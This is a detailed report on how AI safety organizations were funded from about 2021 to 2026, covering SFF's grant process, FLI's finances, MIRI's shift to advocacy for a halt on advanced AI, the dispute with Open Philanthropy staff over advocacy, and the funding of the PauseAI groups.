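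In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), an evaluator from the following year's round complained that decisions took five months, the software was full of bugs, and some evaluators drew curves that did not represent their views. One had valued any money beyond $1.7 million at zero for every applicant, and changed some of the curves after the critic objected. The critic still considered SFF clearly better than nothing and estimated that its grants achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. SFF's staff replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals, and that speculators had approved more than $8 million in fast grants that April and May.

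The same critic wrote that SFF had recently tried to avoid funding a large share of "advocacy" projects. Such a policy would affect campaigners more than slow software would, because they had few other funders. SFF still supported PauseAI in its 2026 main round.

### Matching pledges

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began to offer part of its money as matching pledges, which pay out only if the recipient raises money elsewhere. Applicants choose whether to take part. According to SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, an applicant proposes a matching rate, a target for outside donations, and a baseline amount that it wants as an ordinary grant. The largest pledge it can receive is the target multiplied by the rate.

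SFF gives the example of a fictional group that asks for a $35,000 baseline and a pledge of $2 for every $1 of outside donations, up to $50,000 in donations. The pledge can be at most $100,000. If the evaluators' curves lead to a total award of $100,000, the group gets a $35,000 grant and a $65,000 pledge, and it has to raise $32,500 to collect the full pledge. If the total award is $250,000, it gets the maximum $100,000 pledge and a $150,000 grant.

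Groups that accept this risk get a larger award. The software divides the combined value of SFF's money and the outside donations by the value of SFF's money alone, then multiplies the group's curves by the result. Suppose a group's curve is a straight line that reaches zero at $400,000, and SFF would give it $100,000 matched one to one. On that curve, the first $200,000 is worth about 1.7 times as much as the first $100,000, so the software multiplies the curve by about 1.7. The multiplier is smaller if SFF expects the group to miss its target.

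Money from Tallinn does not count toward the match, whether it comes directly or through an organization he funds. An applicant can also exclude one of its regular large donors, so that it has to find new ones. An applicant that earns only part of the match still receives that part, as long as it comes to at least $10,000 in a quarter.

About $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations, or 28 percent of the total, took this form, including the full amount recommended for MIRI. These pledges suit an organization with many supporters who need a reason to give now. A new group with few supporters could win a large pledge and collect very little of it.

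### The Future of Life Institute

Buterin's 2021 gift to FLI was much larger than everything MIRI had received. He gave FLI a large amount of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke and whose creators had sent him tokens without asking. FLI valued the gift at about $665 million, roughly 45 times Open Philanthropy's total support for MIRI. The amount FLI could spend was probably much lower, because selling so many tokens would push down their price.

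FLI's tax-exempt purpose is to support research and other work that protects life from the dangers of new technologies. In 2023 it organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so its leaders had few objections to advocacy that Open Philanthropy did not favor. It also spent heavily on its own campaigns, so it competed for attention with the groups it might fund.

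The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that it spent $46.2 million that year, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities, $5.8 million on marketing and communications, and $5.0 million on payroll. If all these grants were for AI safety, adding them to the rough count of the field's funding for 2025 would lower Coefficient's share from about 72 to 69 percent.

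FLI ended the year with $5.7 million in assets, or $4.3 million after debts, enough for about five weeks of spending. It was in no danger because a related charity, the Lightcone Foundation, had granted it $45.2 million during the year. FLI's executive director sits on the board of the foundation, which is a different organization from Lightcone Infrastructure. The foundation provided over 99 percent of FLI's income, and FLI did no fundraising.

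The Lightcone Foundation's money most likely comes from Buterin's gift, since no other known donation to FLI is nearly large enough. If so, FLI did not need to keep Buterin or any other donor happy to keep operating. Groups that relied on FLI still had to satisfy the few people who controlled the money.

### Smaller grants and faster decisions

The Long-Term Future Fund started in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and took donations from the public. It favored individuals, independent researchers and new projects, and typically gave between $5,000 and $200,000. A grant that size could pay for someone's first year of work on an unpopular idea, but it could not replace a major donor for an organization like MIRI, which spent $6.5 million in 2024, about twice the fund's total grants in 2025.

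Lightcone Infrastructure launched Lightspeed Grants in 2023 as an offshoot of SFF and aimed to make decisions within 60 days. It used a version of the S-process with about five evaluators, none of whom served on the SFF rounds immediately before and after it. Lightspeed was partly meant to make different ways of distributing Tallinn's money compete. Tallinn was its largest funder and asked SFF to include Lightspeed's $9.62 million in grants in SFF's announcement. Applicants rejected by SFF could therefore try a new panel at Lightspeed, but most of the money still came from Tallinn.

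Chen's Manifund, which also dates from 2023, relies on regranting, in which donors give budgets to individuals who each decide what to support without a committee's approval. Manifund publishes every grant and can pay within days. In 2025 it made 234 grants worth about $6 million in total, an average of roughly $26,000. Regranting suits controversial projects for much the same reason as the S-process, since one willing person is enough. But few regrantors have large budgets, so a big organization would have to persuade many of them.

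### How independent the alternatives were

These funders were independent of Open Philanthropy in that its staff could not veto their grants. They were less independent of each other, and many of the same people were involved in both awarding and receiving grants. MIRI's chief executive helped allocate SFF's money in the year MIRI received its largest SFF award. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, helped design the speculation grants and served as an SFF evaluator in 2021. Lightcone has received SFF money repeatedly. Andrew Critch, who established SFF with Tallinn's support, had worked at MIRI. At least three of the 12 evaluators in 2024 returned in 2025.

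Conflict-of-interest rules limit the most obvious problem, evaluators funding themselves, but do less to reduce the advantage of familiarity. Members of a small community find it easier to judge people they already know, and more than half of the $9.6 million in SFF's second round of 2021 went to groups that identified openly with effective altruism. MIRI and Lightcone had been part of this community for years, so their success with SFF is weak evidence that an unknown group with similar views would have done as well.

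The funders' sources of wealth also overlapped. Buterin's gifts came from cryptocurrency, as did MIRI's largest donation. Tallinn tied his minimum giving for 2021 through 2024 to the price of ether, and in *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a discussion of Anthropic's early investors, he wrote that his giving is correlated with his net worth. Yet his giving withstood the 2022 collapse in cryptocurrency prices, at least in the short term. SFF distributed almost as much that year as it had in 2021, then more than doubled its total in 2023.

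Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested early in the AI company Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million. Semafor reported that instead of taking a board seat himself, Tallinn argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. Tallinn thus trusted a member of Open Philanthropy's staff with an important role even though he disagreed with the organization about policy. His published priorities favored stricter limits on AI than its strategy did.

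SFF also funded groups that Open Philanthropy supported. Its 2025 round recommended about $1 million for RAND, $919,000 for FAR.AI and $289,000 for MATS. MIRI and Lightcone together received $2.9 million, 8.5 percent of the total. The critic of the 2026 round argued that evaluators paid too little attention to this overlap, because Good Ventures is often happy for other donors not to fund groups that it fully funds. An SFF grant to such a group partly saves Good Ventures money and leaves SFF less for groups that Good Ventures will not support.

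SFF was also much smaller than Coefficient. All its rounds from 2019 through 2025 total about $146 million, well under half of what Coefficient directed to AI safety in 2025 alone. This was enough to keep several organizations running, especially ones that already had reserves or loyal donors, but not enough to build a field of them.

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round grew to $63.6 million, partly because Moskovitz became a donor. The fund lists him alongside Tallinn as a source for most of the grants, and his share of the published amounts is about $29 million, or 46 percent.

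## 2023–2024: MIRI's turn to public advocacy and the dispute over it

MIRI had large reserves and no current grant from Open Philanthropy, so it could change course in 2023 without first convincing a funder. That year it shifted its main work from alignment research to persuading governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive in the same period, explained the decision in January 2024.

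### Why MIRI lost hope in alignment research

MIRI had seen little progress on alignment, including in its own work, compared with what it thought necessary. It thought most other researchers were either working on side issues or assuming away the hardest parts of the problem. Time also seemed short. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some of MIRI's staff had expected. In the fall of 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, would arrive. Their median answer was nine years, and the mean was higher, at 14.6 years, partly because one person expected it to take 52.

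Safety research seemed likely to take much longer than nine years. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME in March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that people had needed more than 60 years to get from the first idea of AI to its present abilities. He thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. If both estimates were right, the research would finish about two decades too late.

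Meanwhile, politics looked more promising than before. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a Senate forum that Bourgon attended, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Bourgon still considered policy work very unlikely to succeed, but he chose it because every other plan he knew of seemed even less likely to work.

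Bourgon was comparing two small probabilities, and some of his colleagues estimated them differently. Lisa Thiergart dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and that regulators and AI companies needed rigorous technical arguments more than the public needed philosophical ones. She also doubted that MIRI would achieve much regulation within one to three years. She instead wanted work on safety standards and how to measure compliance with them, which was closer to Open Philanthropy's preferences than MIRI's new strategy was.

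One reader objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence that the problem was too hard. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein found a better idea and the breakthrough came quickly. Another reader worried that if alignment research made progress, or merely seemed to, MIRI would lose its credibility on every other question about AI. MIRI's defenders accepted that risk and replied that people ought to trust MIRI less if it was wrong about the difficulty of alignment. One added that the case for government intervention would be much weaker without the premise that alignment is very difficult.

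### A halt, or at least an off switch

MIRI wanted the major governments to agree on a halt that would last until people understood smarter-than-human AI far better and could keep it away from malicious or careless users. Yudkowsky called for, at minimum, an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, the computations that produce AI models. MIRI did not want a permanent halt and said never building such systems would be a tragedy.

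If governments would not accept a moratorium, MIRI's second choice was an "off switch", meaning the laws, monitoring and technical controls that would let governments later shut down a dangerous project or the whole field.

In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, explained why MIRI would make such large demands so bluntly. Legislators build coalitions by trading concessions, and she expected this to turn most AI laws into ineffective compromises. She thought officials would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they really believed that AI would otherwise kill everyone, including their own children.

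Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and to stay within the Overton window, the range of policies that mainstream politicians will seriously consider. She answered that many organizations were already doing this, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it," she wrote. MIRI accepted that officials might stop inviting it to meetings.

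MIRI planned a fairly conventional outreach effort, using articles, interviews, a new website and a book to reach policymakers, their advisers and voters. It would not organize protests or grassroots campaigns, which it thought other groups could do better, and it would not build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. As a 501(c)(3), it could do only limited lobbying, so it worked with groups that could lobby more freely.

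### The teams MIRI built and the team it closed

MIRI set up a technical governance team to study how a halt could work and to advise officials. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that the team had answered two US government requests for comment, one on AI models that anyone can download and one on government purchases of AI, and had sent comments to the United Nations. The next month, MIRI reported responses to a federal standards agency and to four senators who had proposed a framework for AI risks. By the end of 2025, the team had drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence, according to MIRI (2025). Most of this work was similar to the policy research think tanks do, although few think tanks were designing a halt.

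MIRI's plans for public communication grew faster than its communications team. According to Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, the team started 2024 with two people and hired three more by the end of April. MIRI's staff agreed on the danger and the need for a halt but disagreed about how to explain them. Senior staff knew the many ways clever skeptics misunderstood MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had experience teaching difficult ideas to ordinary audiences. Each group often doubted that the other's approach would work. The new website missed its planned launch dates. Some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published, although they had expected to spend the year mostly on hiring and preparation. A funder assessing the new strategy at the end of 2024 would have had little finished work to judge.

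At the end of June 2024, MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, which had continued the theoretical research that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016. Yudkowsky and Soares, who had originally sponsored the team, no longer expected such work to produce significant results in time. MIRI considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but decided separation made more sense.

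Abram Demski, one of the researchers, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. The decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and more than a month after leaving he had not found new funding. A shortage of money was not the reason MIRI closed the team, as it still had just over two years of reserves at the end of 2024 (MIRI, 2024). It kept a small amount of alignment research in-house.

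### What people at Open Philanthropy wanted instead

Open Philanthropy had no single position on a halt. Several employees published their personal opinions during these years.

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, listed 12 ideas for US policy in April 2023, less than three weeks after Yudkowsky's article. Muehlhauser tentatively favored requiring licenses to develop the most advanced models and to assemble large clusters of the chips used to train them. His list also included independent safety tests, strict information security, clearer legal liability for AI developers, and ways to shut down large computing clusters quickly. The shutdown method could be a power switch that did not depend on a network, so that an attacker could not disable it remotely.

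This last idea is very close to MIRI's off switch. Muehlhauser and MIRI wanted governments to have many of the same powers but disagreed about when to use them. He thought it more important to be able to slow AI during the most dangerous period than to slow it immediately. He also left new international agreements off his list because he had not yet seen a proposal he expected to be both feasible and effective. He thought the United States could adopt a good policy first and then persuade other countries to join.

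Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-founder, was closer to MIRI on the principle of a pause. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would immediately begin a pause, perhaps lasting decades, on more capable AI models, the most important chips and some research on algorithms. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10 and 90 percent if people developed AI soon and in the current way.

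He worried about a partial pause. If a government banned large training runs but let chips and algorithms keep improving, companies could use several years of accumulated improvements at once when the ban ended or they found a way around it. Progress might then be much faster than if nobody had paused. A pause in only some countries could send researchers elsewhere, and a badly enforced one could slow the most careful developers while others continued.

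Karnofsky judged such policies case by case. He thought a US law against training runs above the current scale would probably be good, even before other countries agreed to anything, if it had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could limit the risks. He thought a pause would be bad if it relied on executive orders that the next president would probably overturn.

Karnofsky had spent much of 2023 promoting responsible scaling policies. Under such a policy, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and commits to having certain protections ready before a model reaches each level of ability. If the protections are not ready, it pauses. Karnofsky expected these policies to appeal even to people who thought the dangers distant or small, since the policies would commit a company to stopping only if the dangers appeared. Companies could also discover flaws in the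 rules before governments wrote them into law. He thought regulation would still be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than these policies.

Critics replied that a company's promise to pause is subject to the same competitive pressure that drives it to build larger models. That pressure affects both the decision to stop and the decision to resume. Some also disliked Karnofsky's description of the policies as a good compromise with people with different views, because the compromise included people less worried than he was but left out those who thought the policies far too weak.

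Karnofsky was undecided about whether to campaign for a pause himself, but he wrote in a footnote that at least someone should be trying it, because it would show how far the public could be mobilized. His choice of work is therefore weak evidence that he wanted nobody to campaign for one.

### Whether public advocacy can backfire

In the spring of 2024 Trevor Levin made one of the clearest arguments against MIRI's approach. He helped allocate Open Philanthropy's resources for AI governance but was writing in a personal capacity. In *tlevin's Shortform*, he argued that people in AI safety relied too much on the idea that bold proposals widen the Overton window. In his view, a proposal that sounds extreme can also make its supporters and their more modest ideas look unreasonable. Officials have little time to study any subject, so they judge a proposal by whether it seems credible and widely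 supported. A small reform, by contrast, is often hard to reverse and makes the next one a smaller step.

Levin's main example was the article in which Yudkowsky wrote that governments enforcing a ban should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Levin regularly heard people mention "bombing datacenters" as an obviously extreme idea. Sometimes the comparison seemed to make a milder proposal look sensible, but people often took the idea as a sign that those worried about AI were reckless or did not understand politics. A MIRI staff member who had helped edit the article later called the wording a mistake, since nobody involved had foreseen how readers would take it.

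One of Levin's critics had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers from outside the AI safety community what annoyed them about meetings. None complained that visitors' ideas were too radical. They disliked people who wasted their time, explained things badly or did not understand which committee had to approve what. This evidence is useful but limited, because officials may be reluctant to tell a visitor that ideas like his are the problem. Levin answered that radical proposals are harder to explain well and usually involve more complicated procedures. Adjusting an existing export law is simpler than creating an agency to license training runs.

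Another critic, with long experience in Washington, thought Levin had misread Congress. It now passes fewer bills, and those that pass tend to be either very large reforms or huge packages that absorb many small proposals, which arguably favors asking for a lot. Levin preferred the example of the farm lobby, which has quietly won enormous subsidies by staying on good terms with nearly everyone.

Levin also pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers to report on their most advanced models. He expected the government to build an office, legal authority and experienced staff that later rules could expand. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so this small win was easier to reverse than Levin had expected. Karnofsky had identified the same weakness in a pause made by executive order.

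Modest proposals can polarize people too. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of very expensive AI models but fell far short of a ban. One advocate of plainer speech thought the bill had helped turn prominent Republicans against AI regulation and led some senior Democrats to oppose it. He added that its mild requirements implied that annual safety reports could more or less solve the problem. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so if the advocate was right, moderation lost the movement some support without producing a law.

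Neither side had much systematic evidence. Levin acknowledged this and asked for studies. In reply, one reader cited research on the "radical flank effect", in which a movement's radicals increase public support for its moderates, but noted that other studies found the opposite. Studies of other movements also may not apply well to AI, where few people publicly represent the cause and outsiders can have trouble telling them apart.

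A related objection is that campaigners might succeed in passing a bad law, such as Karnofsky's partial pause. The risk is real, but it also applies to policy work behind the scenes. One critic of that work suspected that its total effect had been harmful. He thought that controls on chip exports had worsened the race between the United States and China, and that voluntary company policies had delayed binding rules. He was not confident about this, but he thought that people working privately had often hidden their real motives and so received too little criticism.

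Advocates may also compete for officials' attention. The executive director of the Center for AI Policy estimated that an average congressional staffer can spend only 20 to 30 minutes a year on AI. If so, one poor meeting could use up much of the time available to other advocates. A former employee of the center replied that a good meeting makes a staffer more interested in the next one, and that a congressman who came to one of its events had since attended others. One congressman is weak evidence. But the objection assumes that the time officials spend on AI is fixed, and by all accounts it had grown since 2022.

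### Political will and the promotion of research

The case for advocacy starts from the claim that good policy ideas already exist but politicians lack the will to adopt them. Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker, agreed with much of this. He wanted people who believed that superintelligence would kill everyone to argue it loudly, because he saw the lack of political will as the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. He gave this reason in a post written while the European Union was still drafting its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

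He was fairly close to that belief. Since 2010 he had concluded from his own reasoning that if anyone built superintelligence under anything like current conditions, everyone would probably die or lose most of their power. He became more agnostic when he also considered other experts' opinions and how often forecasts go wrong. He thought he and Yudkowsky differed mainly in how confident they believed anyone could be about poorly understood technologies, and much less in what they dared to say in public.

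But Muehlhauser thought public argument could achieve only a limited amount while the evidence was unclear, AI had automated little of the economy, and AI failures had killed few people. His examples of progress that came mostly from quiet work were the international network of government AI safety institutes, the draft European code, company scaling policies, export controls on chips, and some technical research, though he noted that public writing about AI risk had influenced many of the people behind this work years earlier.

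If he is right that people are persuaded mainly by events, campaigners can achieve little until AI becomes visibly powerful, but they need to have proposals and contacts ready by then. Bourgon similarly argued for starting early because, even if officials rejected a halt at first, MIRI could lay groundwork for a time when a serious but survivable AI disaster had changed their minds.

Gabriel Alfour, who designed the lobbying plan of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, saw the problem differently. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026), he argued that most politicians had never heard of extinction risk from AI. In his view, policy groups worried about respectability because they thought persuasion would be difficult, when mostly they needed to tell people about the risk. MIRI's early experience gives this some support, since Yudkowsky and his colleagues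 were surprised by how sensibly many nonspecialists reacted. However, it is much easier for an official to hear about a risk and take it seriously in a meeting than to vote for a worldwide halt.

The other main argument for advocacy is that research has little effect unless someone brings it to the people who can use it. The Center for AI Policy's director counted at least three researchers for every advocate in AI governance, and a former employee of the center estimated that advocacy received less than 3 percent of AI safety funding. Both had worked for a group that needed such funding, and their figures depend heavily on whom they counted. The people Muehlhauser praised spent much of their time persuading officials in private, which is arguably also advocacy. Counting them would reduce the imbalance, but there would still be too few groups willing to argue publicly for strong laws.

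Funders have a reason to prefer research, because a failed campaign can do lasting damage, while a failed research project usually just wastes money. This matters less if dangerous AI arrives soon, since research and gradual reform both take time. Levin conceded that if there was no time to build on small wins, it would be better to take a 2 percent chance on the policy one actually thought would work. But he thought gradual reform was still better with as little as five years left, because a group that won something in 2024 and again in 2026 would be in a stronger position in 2029.

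His figure shows how much the argument depends on the odds. If an adequate policy requires three successive wins, the gradual path is more likely to succeed than a direct attempt with a 2 percent chance only if each win has more than about a 27 percent chance once the previous one is achieved. Someone who expects most reforms to fail or be reversed will prefer the direct attempt. But small reforms may do some good on their own, whereas a failed campaign for a worldwide halt may leave only public awareness.

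### The charge about Anthropic

Critics have also suspected that ties to Anthropic shaped Open Philanthropy's preferences. A halt would badly damage Anthropic's business, while company commitments and evaluations would let it keep building.

The ties are well documented. At the top of his post about pausing, Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Muehlhauser disclosed in his list of policies that he sat on Anthropic's board, without pay or shares. Moskovitz had invested in the company, and Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother and Anthropic's chief executive, had advised Open Philanthropy on its 2016 review of MIRI.

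Some of Open Philanthropy's staff later went to work for Anthropic. Karnofsky first left for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2024, explaining that he no longer did much grantmaking and that confusion about his role was a problem for Open Philanthropy, especially given his marriage. He remained on its board, at least at first. He joined Anthropic in January 2025, according to a Wired article quoted in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025). The Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* page describes his job there as designing the company's responsible scaling policy, the type of commitment he had promoted while at Open Philanthropy. Joe Carlsmith followed in November 2025, writing in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of Claude, the company's AI.

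Karnofsky did not deny that the conflict of interest might affect his views. He objected to people inferring from his marriage that he agreed with Anthropic on a particular question, and pointed out that he had publicly favored a worldwide pause. He also believed that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of his wife's shares, if it affected them at all. This answers the charge only in part. Voluntary commitments may cost Anthropic far less than a halt would, so a financial interest could influence which restrictions a person prefers even if all of them cost the company money.

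Muehlhauser, by contrast, had no shares to protect. As a director of Anthropic, he still had a duty to the company and may have wanted it to succeed, but the licensing and liability laws on his list would have burdened it considerably. He later posted a colleague's collection of public criticisms of leading AI companies by Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees. The collection showed that such criticism was possible, but the colleague had chosen the examples for convenience and had to remove two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded.

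Open Philanthropy's disagreement with MIRI goes back to about 2015, and the Amodeis and their colleagues did not start Anthropic until 2021. This counts against the simplest version of the charge, that Open Philanthropy was protecting Anthropic shares when it reviewed MIRI's research. The personal connections are older, though. Moskovitz has credited Daniela Amodei with bringing Karnofsky to San Francisco to meet him and Tuna for the first time, more than a decade before the dispute over a pause. A small group of people had long trusted each other's judgment about AI, and some of them later founded a company based on it. Their shared views could explain both the company and the grants, even if neither caused the other.

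Tallinn invested early in Anthropic but has still funded MIRI's campaign through SFF, so an investment in Anthropic does not necessarily stop a donor from supporting people who want to halt its work. Close personal ties may have more influence than an investment, since people tend to trust the judgment of family and friends, and Tallinn's example does not rule that out.

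## 2023–2026: How groups campaigning for a pause or a ban paid for their work

When MIRI began to argue publicly for a halt in 2023, it still held almost $24 million from earlier donors. The people who made similar demands through street protests and appeals to parliaments started with almost no money. Three of their organizations, PauseAI, PauseAI US and PauseAI UK, now raise money separately. A fourth, ControlAI, wants a ban on superintelligence and seeks a few very large donors.

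### PauseAI, the Dutch foundation

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as a group on the chat platform Discord. Volunteers held weekly calls, handed out flyers and wrote to politicians, and some founded groups in their own countries. The network's legal body is a Dutch foundation established in February 2024. Donations to it are tax-deductible, and its board members are unpaid. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, the foundation's first financial year ran until the end of 2025, so its first annual report was not due until mid-2026.

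PauseAI wants an international treaty to stop the training of the most capable general-purpose AI systems until people know how to keep them safe. It tries to show politicians that enough voters care about this to make acting worthwhile. By mid-2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. Eight members of the European Parliament came to its conference in Brussels in February 2026.

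PauseAI's website lists donations totaling about €715,000 from 2023 to December 2025. About €423,000 of that, or 59 percent, came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2025. FLI's share of PauseAI's 2025 income must have been higher, since the €715,000 includes two earlier years in which FLI gave nothing. FLI was the dominant funder of a group known for its volunteers and small donors, and PauseAI relied on it at least as heavily as MIRI had relied on Open Philanthropy between 2016 and 2021. The other donors together gave about €292,000, or less than €100,000 a year.

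PauseAI also received an advertising grant of $10,000 a month from Google, whose AI laboratory is a regular target of its protests. If PauseAI used all of it, the free advertising was worth about as much each year as the cash from all its donors except FLI combined.

FLI had organized the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, so PauseAI had little need to soften its demand to please FLI. But PauseAI would have lost most of its income if FLI had changed its mind or had less to spend. Vitalik Buterin was by far FLI's largest donor, so much of the money for PauseAI's work in 15 countries probably came from his single gift of cryptocurrency.

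Hiring staff increased this dependence. When PauseAI drew up earlier funding scenarios, it had about €90,000 in the bank and very low costs, because almost everyone worked for free. It could have continued like that for a long time. Maxime Fournes became chief executive in December 2025 and built a paid team. By June 2026, PauseAI needed about $300,000 a year just to keep that team and hold two conferences, and it had enough money to last until October.

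PauseAI's leaders calculated that the organization had spent less than $600,000 since 2023. They wanted about $1 million a year to expand, partly to hire a fundraising director so that the organization's survival would never again depend on a single grant. With $3.5 million a year, they would also run paid campaigns and give national groups roughly ten times as much support.

PauseAI then got most of what it had asked for. In its 2026 main round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $1,497,000 for PauseAI, including $1,017,000 from Jaan Tallinn and $480,000 from Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn also provided a separate $38,000 for the German group. The larger award was nearly twice PauseAI's total donations through 2025. It would cover five years at the survival budget or 18 months of the $1 million plan.

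The award made Tallinn a larger donor to PauseAI than FLI had been. He has served on FLI's board since its founding, so PauseAI's two main funders are less independent of each other than they appear.

### Volunteer stipends and microgrants

PauseAI spends a little of its money on volunteer stipends of €175 a month, which it says can enable someone who helps for a few hours on weekends to lead a national group. In December 2025 it set out to raise €21,000, enough to fund ten volunteers for a year. PauseAI US, by comparison, was paying an average of about $87,000 a year for each employee. In most of the countries where PauseAI works, €175 a month is not enough to live on, so the stipend mainly helps people who already have other income or savings.

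PauseAI gives microgrants, typically below €2,000, for single projects with a clear end, such as renting a hall, making a video, surveying the public or drafting a policy. Applicants must already be registered volunteers, and national groups that apply must have a signed agreement with the foundation. The organizing director and the chief executive decide within a month. The volunteer then signs a letter that sets out the amount and the expected results, usually receives the money in advance, and reports back within a month of finishing. Anyone who fails to deliver or report cannot get another grant.

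PauseAI has spent more than €40,000 on these projects, about 6 percent of what donors gave through 2025. If none received more than €2,000, it has funded at least 20 projects. A volunteer movement spends most of its money on staff who train people and keep local groups going. Some groups closed, and several others nearly did, when one or two active members moved away or became busy.

PauseAI France is the main example of a group that no longer needs central funding. It has more than a hundred paying members and pays its own staff. Fournes spent two years building it full-time without pay, so its apparent independence also depended on having an organizer who could afford to.

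### PauseAI US

Holly Elmore, who had spent a decade organizing in the effective altruism movement, left her job at a research organization to campaign for a pause. She explained in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that donations of about $400 to $10,000 each from individuals made this possible. Lightspeed, the fast grant program that Tallinn largely funded, also gave her a grant. She later founded PauseAI US, which is independent of the Dutch foundation.

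PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit, so it can do only limited lobbying. It organizes protests, often outside AI companies' offices, and asks members of Congress to support a treaty. By November 2024 its organizing director had spoken to 16 congressional offices and planned to visit more than 50 others over the next six months.

The group reported revenue of $288,319 on its 2024 tax filing. It expected to spend almost exactly that much in a normal year, with about $260,000 going to salaries, $24,000 to running costs and up to $15,000 to events. That fall, it learned that SFF had given it nothing in its main funding round. Elmore had not expected this, because the group had received several of SFF's fast speculation grants. The group had enough money to last until the end of December, and she asked the public for $150,000 to keep it running until mid-2025.

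One supporter responded with $90,000, the value of one bitcoin at the time. If the money arrived before the end of the year, it made up nearly a third of the group's income for 2024. Such a gift from a stranger is good evidence that a group can survive a large funder's refusal, though it gives other groups little reason to count on doing the same.

Elmore also entered the group in a vote on how to divide a pool of donations, held on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The group ranked high but just missed a share. She spent a lot of time answering voters' questions, and some readers donated separately. She did not take part the next year, mainly because her father was dying and the vote was not a high enough priority for the little time she had.

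Around the end of 2025, Elmore wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that PauseAI US had a budget of $440,000 for the coming year, with a staff of three. She hoped to raise $1 million so that the group could hire and build up reserves. The Future of Life Institute then recommended a grant of $200,000, or 45 percent of the $440,000 budget. The institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) describes the grant's purpose as public awareness and community engagement and does not mention lobbying.

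Elmore's appeal was also an angry attack on its likely readers. She wrote that effective altruists had become complicit in building dangerous AI and were no longer worth trying to persuade. Some readers who agreed with much of her case thought this would drive away undecided people. Another thought it would attract those tired of the movement's manners and its closeness to AI companies. Elmore replied that people should support a pause on its merits, whether or not she was nice to them.

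She also denied that her group had trouble raising money. She said it had many funders, including the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and thought its finances were more diverse and robust than those of most effective altruist charities, which in her view got all their money from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund. The comparison is fair for a charity with a single donor, but SFF did not include PauseAI US in any of its main rounds from 2024 through 2026, and one FLI grant could cover almost half of the group's costs.

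The shared name can also affect fundraising. When the Dutch foundation asked for donations in 2026, one reader argued that donors could not assess it without knowing more about how PauseAI US had behaved and how the two organizations had developed together. The foundation's staff replied that PauseAI US was a separate organization with different leaders, and promised a fuller account later.

### PauseAI UK

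PauseAI UK did not have to raise its own money until 2026, because the Dutch foundation paid for everything. Its staff and activities cost about £100,000 a year. Its director, Joseph Miller, is also studying for a doctorate in AI safety at Oxford.

For that money, PauseAI UK organized two international conferences for the wider network and arranged the event in the European Parliament. It also wrote an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking a promise about safety testing. More than 60 British politicians signed it. TIME had established that the company did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months after the letter, Google provided early access to Gemini 3 Pro, according to Miller's *One Year of PauseAI UK*. The letter may have helped, but Google could have had other reasons.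 Several of the politicians who signed also spoke in a parliamentary debate the group helped organize that December.

In February 2026 PauseAI UK marched with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned mostly with present harms from AI, to the London offices of several AI companies. About 300 people took part, and PauseAI UK calls it the largest protest about AI so far. Miller kept a separate sign-up page and separate demands for his group to keep its message about future systems distinct.

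PauseAI's new structure made each national group a separate legal entity that had to raise its own money. The Dutch foundation could pay for PauseAI UK only until the end of June 2026, and when Miller announced this, he had no funding for the group after that date. Individual donors gave about £5,000 at first.

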